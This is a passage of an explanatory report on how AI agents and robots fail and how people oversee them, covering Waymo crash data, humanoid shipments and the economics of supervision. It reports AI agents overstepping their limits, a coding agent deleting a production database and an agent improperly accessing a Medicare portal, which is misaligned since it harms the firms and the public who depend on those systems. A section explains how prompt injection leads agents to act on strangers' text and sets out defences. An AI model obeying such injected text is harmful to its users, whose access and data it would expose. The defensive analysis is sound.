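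Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models won't be enough to prevent all of these failures, just as an organisation of capable people can fail if it has a bad structure. Their evidence can't settle this, because it comes from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and some failures, such as repeating a step, became rarer soon afterwards. The conclusion is more convincing for handoffs, because the second agent can't use a note that the system's designer never arranged to pass on, however capable the first agent is.

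Handoffs become harder when the agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the list to agents that each serve their own principal and keep their own private data, such as a firm's invoice agent and a customer's payment agent. Some failures are the same as before, such as when an agent delegates work but doesn't use the result, or detects a problem but changes nothing. Others can arise only between agents like these. For example, the invoice agent might never discover that the payment agent could have confirmed a transfer.

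Counting failed runs also misses errors that did not decide the outcome. *MASIF* (2026) studies these errors in both successful and failed runs. For example, one agent may copy a wrong amount that a later agent happens to look up again. The run succeeds, but the first agent can still make the same error, and another team of agents may have no step that corrects it.

### Prompt injection

The failures described so far can happen without anyone intending harm. Strangers can also cause failures deliberately through prompt injection, in which they put text in material an agent reads and the agent wrongly treats that text as an instruction.

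The weakness arises because a model receives the manager's instructions and the customers' emails as a single sequence of tokens. Conventional software can keep commands apart from data. For example, a well-built database stores a customer's name without ever trying to run it as a command. A model has no such firm boundary. Developers can train it to give the user's instructions priority over those in a document, which makes it less likely to follow the document's instructions but doesn't rule it out.

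The agent also has its user's permissions. If a sentence in a stranger's email leads the model to output a tool call, the harness executes it like any other, using the manager's access to the accounts, so the stranger doesn't need her password.

An action caused by prompt injection may look just like an agent exceeding its authority, but it has a different cause, and the risk must be estimated differently. Normal tasks expose an agent's weaknesses by chance, whereas an outsider who writes text the agent will read can keep trying new wording to find some that works. The agent's average failure rate in normal use is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform under attack.

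Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested OpenClaw-type agents, which run continuously on a user's computer with access to files, passwords and outside services. They ran 406 attack tasks on each of 15 combinations of model and platform. Before each run, they planted marked credentials in the agent's workspace, and afterwards searched for the markers in places where they should never appear, such as outgoing messages.

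The attacks succeeded in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the combination. These rates cover prompt injection as well as malicious add-ons, tampering with the agent's memory and settings, and leaks of credentials to outside services. Every task contained an attack, so the rates don't measure how often users come to harm. The newest models in the comparison, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are now several versions old.

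The comparison between platforms should stay useful longer than the individual attack success rates. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 70% of the time on the least protected platform and 22% on SeClaw, a version with added defences, although part of that improvement came from removing features that attackers could use. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was near 22% on every platform, and the defences made almost no difference. Attacks using one kind of add-on, which runs with the platform's full privileges, always succeeded against every model on platforms without added defences. A more careful model can help but can't protect an agent whose harness is already compromised.

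A success rate of 22% is still far too high for an agent that reads mail from strangers, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that resists a certain kind of text once will often resist it again.

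Since nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore such text, the safer approach is to limit what happens if it doesn't. A leak needs three things at once, namely private data, untrusted content and the power to act outside the system. An agent should have at most two of them:

| What the agent lacks | Example | What a stranger's text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | An agent that reads public websites and posts summaries | Make it publish something false |
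| Untrusted content | An agent that reads the firm's own accounts and sends invoices | Nothing, as long as no stranger's text gets into the accounts |
| Power to act outside | An agent that reads customers' emails and the accounts, and drafts replies | Mislead the person who reads the drafts |

The invoice agent has all three if it also reads customers' replies. The firm could split the work between two agents. The first would read the replies, with no access to the accounts, and return only an invoice number and a yes or no for whether the customer disputes it. The second would write the reminders, and an ordinary script would send them only to addresses already on file. The split would achieve little without restrictions on what the first agent can return, because it could pass the stranger's text to the second.

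This rule applies two older principles of computer security that Niu and colleagues find missing from current OpenClaw-type agents. Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs, whereas an add-on for these agents can typically do everything the agent can. Mediation means checking what crosses the system's outer boundary. Both make an agent less useful, because much of a personal assistant's appeal is that it can read any message, look up anything and reply, and the rule forbids that combination.

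### What incident counts leave out

Companies that sell AI software have begun to publish surveys in which most firms report trouble with agents. IT Brew describes a survey of more than 400 IT leaders by Kore.ai, which sells agent software. In it, 72% said agents were operating with unmanaged risk, 82% said agents took consequential actions without proper human oversight, and 93% said reversing agents' improper actions cost significant money.

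The first two figures are opinions about controls, and a respondent could agree with both without having had an incident. Fewer respondents reported actual losses from agent failures: 42% lost revenue from security incidents, 31% lost revenue from malfunctions and breaches of service agreements, and 28% lost customers.

The 93% is harder to interpret. It may not mean that 93% of firms have had to reverse something an agent did, because 70% of the same respondents said they lacked proper visibility into their agents and could not identify failures. At least 63% must have both reported the cost of fixing failures and said they couldn't find them. Some may have been describing what a reversal would cost if they needed one.

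Every respondent worked at an organisation that was already running agents, so the survey has no comparison group. Clerks and conventional software also lose firms money and customers, and the survey can't show whether agents lose more.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would lack a denominator, the number of runs in which something could have gone wrong. Suppose two firms answer honestly whether they had at least one incident last year:

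| | Runs in a year | Incidents per run | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| Firm B | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 86% |

Firm B's agents are a hundred times safer per run, but Firm B is more likely to report an incident because it runs them far more often. As firms give agents more work, the share of firms reporting an incident can rise towards 100% even while agents get steadily safer.

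Public incident databases have the same gap. The OECD's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is evidence that such a loss can happen, but nobody knows how many other coding agents did similar work that day without trouble. Entries can also reflect early impressions of an incident. The AI-generated summary of this one records "significant data loss", though Railway restored the data.

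Incident counts also depend on monitoring, because a developer that watches its agents closely will report more incidents than one that doesn't, even if their agents behave identically. In September, Marles said that OpenAI's contact with three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. At the October hearing, Kwon described another improper access, which OpenAI had reported to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours because of its new monitoring. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar case on Australian sites.

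The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age, but most of those runs may never have touched an outside system. A useful rate would divide the number of incidents by the number of runs that could have caused one. A firm can approximate this rate for its own invoice agent by dividing the number of emails that staff later have to correct by the number the agent sends, though the result will leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed.

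## Robots and vehicles

Companies that run driverless taxis in the United States must report their crashes, and the largest, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive. Dividing crashes by distance gives a failure rate, which nobody has for most software agents. This makes driverless taxis the best-measured case of AI acting in the physical world. Their record is good, though it covers a narrow kind of driving. General-purpose robots have no comparable record. Makers have shipped tens of thousands of them, many for shows and research, and they often fail at ordinary tasks in published tests.

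### From words to movements

Factories have used robots for decades, but most of these robots repeat a programmed movement, and each part has to arrive in the same place every time. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a foundation model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In principle, it lets one robot do many jobs without a new program for each.

Developers usually start with a model that has learned from images and text on the web and can already tell a mug from a bowl. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, until it can continue an image and an instruction with a movement, much as an LLM continues a sentence with a word. If someone tells the robot to put the mug in the sink, it works like this:

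1. Cameras photograph the scene, and sensors measure the angle of each joint.
2. The model receives the images, the measurements and the instruction.
3. It outputs a short series of positions for the arm and gripper, covering perhaps a second.
4. Motors carry out the movements.
5. New images show where the mug is now, and the model runs again.

π0.5, a well-known VLA, learned from web data and robot data. According to *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), it shows promise at making beds, cleaning and sorting objects.

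Robot data are scarce. People have filled the web with text and pictures for their own reasons, but hardly anyone has recorded the joint angles of an arm as it picks up a mug. A person typically has to guide a robot through the task by remote control, which takes at least as long as the task itself. Fifty two-minute demonstrations would take 100 minutes, so recording fifty for each of a thousand tasks would take about 1,700 hours, and a robot with a different hand might need new recordings. Simulated robots are easier to record, but it is hard to simulate exactly how a wet plate slips or a towel folds.

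General-purpose robot models still need training on demonstrations. In two of the settings in *World Action Planner* (2026), researchers gave π0.5 and a rival model 40 to 50 demonstrations before testing them. When the demonstrations are too alike, a model tends to memorise particular paths of movement instead of learning the skill. *GAE* (2025) explains that such models do much worse when the camera moves or an unfamiliar object appears.

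### What changes when the agent has a body

A car going 65 miles an hour covers about 29 metres every second, so developers have to trade some of the model's deliberation for faster responses.

Machines also wear out. Rubber pads on a gripper become smooth, or someone knocks a camera a few degrees to one side. A robot that passed its tests in January may behave differently in June even if its software hasn't changed, so its owner has to keep testing it.

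A firm can limit the harm a software agent does by limiting its permissions, but this doesn't stop a heavy robot arm from hitting someone within reach. Fences reduce this risk, as do sensors that stop the arm when a person comes near, but both keep people and robots apart.

A robot cannot return to a checkpoint after a mistake. If it knocks over a jug, its second attempt starts with water on the floor. This is one reason developers are adding world models, which predict how a scene will change if the robot makes a given movement. *World Action Planner* tests a system that uses such a model to search through predicted outcomes before the robot acts.

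Even stopping can be dangerous, because a walking robot may fall over if its motors lose power. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. A car that stops in the road is safer than one that drives blind, but it blocks the traffic behind it.

### A picking robot that is right 99.9% of the time

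Suppose a warehouse robot tries to pick 1,000 items an hour from bins and succeeds 99.9% of the time, so it fails once an hour on average. If each failure stops the robot until someone clears it, the chance of getting through an hour without help is 0.999^1000, or 37%, and the chance for an eight-hour shift is about one in 3,000.

The robot may still be worth having, depending on how many of them one person can look after. If each failure takes three minutes to clear:

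| Success rate per pick | Calls for help per robot per hour | Robots that would keep one person fully busy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 20 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 200 |

In practice one person could serve fewer robots, because several sometimes fail at once and some have to wait. But each extra nine in the success rate, such as an improvement from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the labour by a factor of ten. Most laboratory tests would not detect that improvement.

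It would also be nearly invisible in a demonstration. In ten minutes the robot makes about 167 picks. At 99% it would complete them all without an error 19% of the time, so a company that filmed five attempts could expect about one perfect video. A tester needs about 3,000 consecutive successful picks to show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. The test would have to use the warehouse's own goods, including the torn bags and the bottles that roll.

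### Success rates of general-purpose robots

Published results for general-purpose models are far below 99.9%. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) compares several models in simulation after fine-tuning each on 50 examples. π0.5 succeeds 96.9% of the time on LIBERO, an older set of tasks, but 41.4% of the time on RoboCasa, which simulates everyday household work. Its success rate is only 21.5% on the RoboCasa tasks that involve picking something up and putting it elsewhere. The paper's own model succeeds 50.0% of the time on RoboCasa overall.

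The drop in performance from LIBERO to RoboCasa resembles the drop for software agents from closed test sites to live websites. Even RoboCasa is lenient in one way, because the models were trained for it.

Testing real robots in unfamiliar arrangements is slow, so the tests tend to be small. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes more than 800 trials with seven models, each trial lasting 90 seconds. One of the models, ACT, an older method for learning from demonstrations that serves as a baseline, succeeded in 9 of 50 trials (18%) on familiar variants of the tasks and 3 of 40 (8%) on unfamiliar ones. Two of those three successes were at putting bread on a plate. With so few trials, chance could explain the difference between the two rates. ACT's results are also a poor guide to what the best models can do.

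*APT* (2026) cites newer general-purpose models, such as π0.7, so 41% or 50% should not be taken as the limit. But a model would have to improve enormously to go from failing half its attempts to failing one in a thousand. It will more plausibly reach that level first on a few tasks its owner has trained it on intensively.

### How many humanoids, and what they do

A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human form, usually two arms and a head on a body that walks or rolls. Humanoids are attractive because they could use the doors, tools and workbenches people already have. The consultancy Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

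Sales then grew fast, though estimates of how fast differ. There are at least four counts for the first half of 2026. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's count; The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* gives Counterpoint Research's; Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives IDC's; and 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body.

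| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global (WAM) | About 19,100 | Over 97% |
| Counterpoint (The Standard) | Over 22,000 | At least 86%, from the top five makers alone |
| IDC (Gasgoo) | Nearly 25,000 | 77.9% |
| Chinese industry body (廖) | Over 40,000 from China alone | 97% |

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (El Diario Web, 2026) reports that Unitree, the second-largest maker, objects to counting wheeled robots, which its larger rival AgiBot sells. The industry body, which has an obvious reason to prefer a large number, gives a count about twice the lowest one.

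The counts also seem to conflict about use. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial applications at more than 70% of shipments. Counterpoint's breakdown, as El Diario Web reports it, sounds much less like industry:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% |
| Producing data, and research | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
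| Logistics | 4.9% |

The two may be compatible if a robot that dances at a trade fair counts as "commercial". All the rows other than data and research would then qualify, and together they add up to 70.3%. "Industrial and commercial" would include three robots that perform or greet visitors for each one that makes or moves goods. Manufacturing and logistics together accounted for 17.7%, or about 3,900 robots worldwide in six months.

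Shipments roughly measure access to robots rather than use, since a factory can take delivery of a robot and leave it unused. 廖 describes leading makers as piloting robots on trial factory lines. The article's photograph shows humanoids sorting smartphones on a conveyor belt at a conference in Beijing. This is evidence that they can do the task, but a factory manager would also want to know how many phones they sort in an hour, how often someone has to step in, and whether both figures hold up after three months. AgiBot's chief scientist, Luo Jianlan, said in January that the industry had so far been "handling many tasks with limited proficiency", and hoped 2026 would be the turning point.

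The counts also don't separate robots that act on their own from robots that a person operates remotely. In the best-known case of remote operation, Tesla's humanoids relied on human help at an event in late 2024. Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, recalls a video of one falling over after it copied its operator taking off a headset. One event two years ago can't show how common remote operation is today. Developers also have a legitimate use for remote operation, which is to collect demonstrations, and more than a quarter of the robots Counterpoint counted went to data and research. A video of a robot folding laundry is weak evidence that it can act on its own unless the robot's maker discloses who or what was controlling the arms.

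### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its latest peer-reviewed crash comparison, by Waymo researchers and collaborators (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), crashes with other vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction.

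On its website, Waymo applies the same method to newer data, covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The baseline comes from police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this baseline towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. On this basis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The second figure implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

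The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison of robotaxis and human drivers in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read the written account of each reported crash from July 2021 to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. In 78% of the reports for all companies, they decided that a reasonable person would not have. Their human baseline covers whole urban areas and is not corrected for unreported crashes.

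| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough to report to police |
| Waymo's crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers' crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference, all cities | 82% lower | 68% lower |
| Difference, San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |

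Estimates of the human baseline differ widely, as the San Francisco row shows. Waymo puts human drivers there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put them at 1.27. Waymo is right that a taxi in the crowded centre should be compared with other cars in the centre, but its correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without that correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Still, the two groups have different methods and interests, and both find a large reduction that no plausible change of baseline removes.

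A third comparison uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and 90% lower than for people driving new cars with modern safety features. So the difference isn't mainly due to Waymo's cars being newer.

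Other limits are harder to remove:

- The human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that Waymo improves on current traffic, not that it drives as well as a careful person.
- Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt.
- The cities in Waymo's comparison get no appreciable snow, and its baseline makes no adjustment for the time of day.
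- Deaths are too rare to compare. At the human rate in the IIHS data, 50 million miles would bring about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but an average driver would also have none about a third of the time.

All these comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. An Arizona news report, *Data*, describes a death in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Others ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, a smaller reduction that could be due to chance.

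### Remote help, recalls and a freeway ban

When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, such as a blocked lane, it can request advice from a remote human agent. In early 2026, about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and roughly half of the agents were in the Philippines, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the agents "do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help*.

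The numbers support his claim. If all 3,000 cars were on the road and every human agent worked without a break, each car would get an average of 1.4 minutes of attention an hour. People can't be doing much of the driving at that ratio, though they may be making some of the hardest decisions. Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars send requests for help.

Waymo's recalls show more about what goes wrong. A robotaxi recall usually means that the company remotely sends a software update to the whole fleet. CBS News reports the first recall, Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* the second, and Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* the third. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* and Hale's (2026) *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix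 Isn't Ready Yet* give different numbers of vehicles for the two recalls filed in November.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded roads but didn't always stop |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into closed freeway construction zones, at least 13 times |
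| November 2026 (two recalls) | 3,871 or 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes; had trouble at intersections where people direct the traffic |

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides only in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 because of construction zones and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. At the end of November it still had no final fix for how its cars handle closed lanes.

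The events on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have appeared in the crash comparisons, which exclude freeways anyway. The events are still serious because road workers stand in closed lanes.

The incidents also show how a fleet differs from human drivers. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so three of them can make the same mistake at the same place. Shared software also means that one correction reaches every car. Waymo had new restrictions for flooded roads in place on the day of the first incident, but its July return to the freeways shows that a quick correction isn't always enough.

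Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles, although its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Whether robots can follow the same path

Waymo's cars are reliable in large part because the company limited what they attempted at first. They drive only on roads the company has mapped, in cities it has chosen. Google began the project in 2009, and the public service in Phoenix began in 2020. Waymo added freeways five years later, although co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said they had been a goal from the start. He called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. In Phoenix, the distance driven without a human driver grew from 74,000 miles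 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, so the early mistakes happened when the cars were driving relatively few miles.

When the driving system is uncertain, the car can also slow down, pull over or request advice, all of which are tolerable. One company owns the fleet, sees every failure and can withdraw a capability overnight, as Waymo did with freeways.

Operating within a limited area does not guarantee safety. Cruise, a General Motors company, also limited where its driverless cars operated, but in 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise ended its driverless service that October. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other companies or to the places where Waymo goes next.

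Some of Waymo's method suits robots well. A warehouse can fence off an area, give a robot one job there, and have a person on call. A failure might only mean a dropped parcel. Picking mixed goods in a fenced area is a better early use for a vision-language-action (VLA) model than housework, because the goods vary too much for a programmed movement but the surroundings hardly change.

Such limits make a general-purpose robot less general. If a humanoid may do only one job at one bench, a cheaper machine bolted to the floor might do it just as well. A home robot is hard to limit this way, because its owner wants it to cope with whatever is in the house, and no company can map every kitchen drawer in advance.

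Manipulating objects also differs from driving because a robot has to touch things with the right force to do its work, while a car mostly has to avoid touching anything. A car can pull over when something goes wrong, but a robot halfway through lifting a pan of hot oil has no equivalent way to stop safely. Progress is also easier to measure in driving, which has a natural unit, the mile, and decades of police records on how people perform. Nobody keeps similar records for household tasks, such as the number of plates people break per thousand washed, so a robot maker that wanted to publish a comparison like Waymo's would first have to collect data on human performance.

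Luo answers that deploying more robots will produce more data and so better models. This is plausible, and it resembles Waymo's growth in Phoenix. But Waymo's cars all gathered data on one task, while robots in shops, theatres and factories do different tasks, and data from greeting visitors does little to help a robot tighten a screw.

### China's humanoid boom

China promotes embodied AI as part of its AI Plus programme, but on 27 November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, which sets economic strategy, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that more than 150 companies were making them and that the country had to keep very similar products from flooding the market and squeezing out real research, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Warns of Bubble Risks in Booming Humanoid Robots Arena* (2025). BusinessGhana's *A humanoid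 robot shaped bubble is forming* reports that more than half of those companies were start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and that the robots had few proven uses.

Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) reports that Beijing would still speed up research on core technologies and support sites for training and testing robots, despite the commission's complaint about imitators. This is consistent if the aim is fewer, better companies, but support for the whole sector also attracts imitators.

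A year later, the boom has continued. By most counts, humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were about four or five times those of a year earlier. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the full year, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million in 2030. Unitree also had a very successful stock market debut.

The growth has gone to very few firms. AgiBot and Unitree made 74% of the shipments Counterpoint counted, and the top five makers made 86%, leaving about 3,100 robots for everyone else. If China still has 150 makers, the other 145 shipped an average of about 21 each in six months, or fewer if foreign companies sold any. Few of them can survive on that for long without outside money, so the planners' concern about crowding looks justified.

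Rising shipments don't show whether the leaders are overvalued too, because sales can grow for years during a bubble. Customers' reasons for buying matter more. A theatre that rents a dancing robot may lose interest once the novelty fades. A laboratory that buys robots to produce training data expects the same future as the investors do, and would stop buying if that future looked further away. Those two uses made up about 60% of the shipments Counterpoint counted. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake them within five years. The best early evidence of that would be factories ordering more robots at full price after finishing a trial.

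## What human oversight can catch, and what it costs

Waymo keeps about 70 people on duty to advise 3,000 cars, and firms that use software agents also rely on people to step in when something goes wrong. Human oversight means people approving, reviewing, monitoring or stopping an agent's actions. Whether an agent is worth using depends on the supervisor's performance as well as its own. An agent that fails a third of its tasks can still be worth using if a supervisor catches most of the failures cheaply.

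### Four kinds of oversight

A supervisor can intervene before an action, during a run or afterwards. With the invoice agent, the office manager would need different knowledge each time:

| Kind of oversight | What she does | What she must know | How fast she must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Reads each reminder before it goes out | What the action will do, and whether this customer really owes the money | At her own pace, because the agent waits |
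| Monitoring during a run | Watches the log as the agent works | What a normal run looks like | Before the next harmful step, often within seconds |
| Review of the result | Compares the finished work with the original records | What a correct result contains, including anything the agent left out | Before anyone relies on the result |
| Stopping or undoing | Cuts off the agent's access, or restores the accounts | That something is wrong, and what the agent has changed | Before the next irreversible step, or before others build on the error |

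Requiring approval gives the human overseer the most time to catch a mistake, but she has to respond to requests often, and they may not include the information she needs. For example, a polite payment reminder for the right amount looks fine unless she knows that the customer paid yesterday.

Monitoring requires quicker reactions than other forms of oversight. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds, so anyone watching would have had to understand the command and stop it within that time. Monitoring works better for problems that develop more slowly, such as an agent that keeps repeating a search or is working in the wrong folder.

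Review suits work that nobody uses until someone has checked it, such as code or a draft report. It comes too late for an email that the agent has already sent. Omissions are also hard to spot, because a reviewer who sees three correct reminders can't tell from them that a fourth customer should have received one.

Being able to stop an agent or undo its actions limits the damage, but someone has to discover the problem first. That ability did not help in the Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered nearly eight weeks later.

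Some oversight happens before the agent starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Besides monitoring agents and reviewing their work, these developers set limits in advance and worked out a plan with the agent. A developer who agrees to a plan approves a whole course of action instead of one step.

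### When supervised delegation pays

Suppose a person can do a task herself at a cost of *H*. If the firm delegates the task, it pays *a* for the agent and *v* for someone to check the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and then there is nothing more to pay. If the agent fails, the checker notices with probability *d*, and a person does the task at cost *H*. If she doesn't notice, the firm suffers a loss of *L*. The expected cost of delegating is

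*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)[*dH* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

Delegation pays when this is less than *H*.

Suppose *H* is $60, *a* is $2, *v* is $12, *p* is 0.625 and *d* is 0.9. These inputs are invented, though the success rate happens to match GPT-6 Astra's in ShellBench. The agent and the check cost $14 per task. If a missed failure costs $500, the average failure costs 0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $500, or $104. Failures happen 37.5% of the time, so they add an average of $39 per task. The average total is $53, so delegating saves $7 per task.

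The saving is sensitive to the other inputs:

| Loss from a missed failure | Agent's success rate | Share of failures caught | Expected cost | Cheaper than $60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 62.5% | 90% | $53.00 | Yes |
| $1,000 | 62.5% | 90% | $71.75 | No |
| $1,000 | 90% | 90% | $29.40 | Yes |
| $1,000 | 90% | 50% | $67.00 | No |

With the original success rate, delegation stops saving money once a missed failure costs more than about $687. A better agent makes a big difference (third row), but only if the supervisor stays alert. In the last row, she becomes less careful because the agent is usually right, and the saving disappears. In that case, 5% of tasks end in an undetected failure, compared with 3.75% for the worse agent and the more careful supervisor.

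By the same reasoning, checking every result saves money if *v* is less than (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *H*). With a $500 loss and the other inputs unchanged, that holds until the agent succeeds about 97% of the time. Above that rate, the firm should still check a sample, or it won't find out when a new version of the model makes the agent worse.

The formula favors human work because it leaves out losses from people's own mistakes. A fair comparison would add the expected loss from those mistakes to *H*. The formula also uses an average loss, so it is a poor guide when a single failure could ruin the firm. Some laws require human oversight regardless of cost.

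### How people supervise in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest study of how people supervise agents, analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Part of it covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

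Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and intervening when needed.

That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. As the company acknowledges, experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so there is often little to interrupt. But by January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, which is a long time for a person to monitor.

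The study also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

These percentages are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls, and staff who checked its judgements found that it had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the results may not carry over to law or finance, where checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it.

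Surveyed developers describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of software practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. Time pressure, fatigue or too much information led 42.1% to sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning. One interviewee said that following the agent too closely made them "a maintainer of AI" rather than someone who benefits from it. In the formula, a high enough *v* cancels the benefit of delegating, so skipping a check can be sensible where a mistake would do little harm.

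### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a system less closely because it usually works. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes it as a general expectation that the technology will work, held without knowing whether it will.

The idea comes from older research, much of it on pilots and later on drivers. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that automation leaves people to handle failures but takes away the routine practice that would have prepared them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a later review, which explained complacency as people paying less attention to whatever a machine is handling. These studies are useful background, but a pilot watching instruments has a different job from a programmer reading code.

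*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's point to agents. It argues that people are least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where oversight matters most, and that supervising weakens the skills a supervisor needs. Experiments with agents have so far mainly tested the first claim, because skills take longer to decline than a laboratory session lasts.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had a visible defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, such as mishandling an unusual case, that the checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

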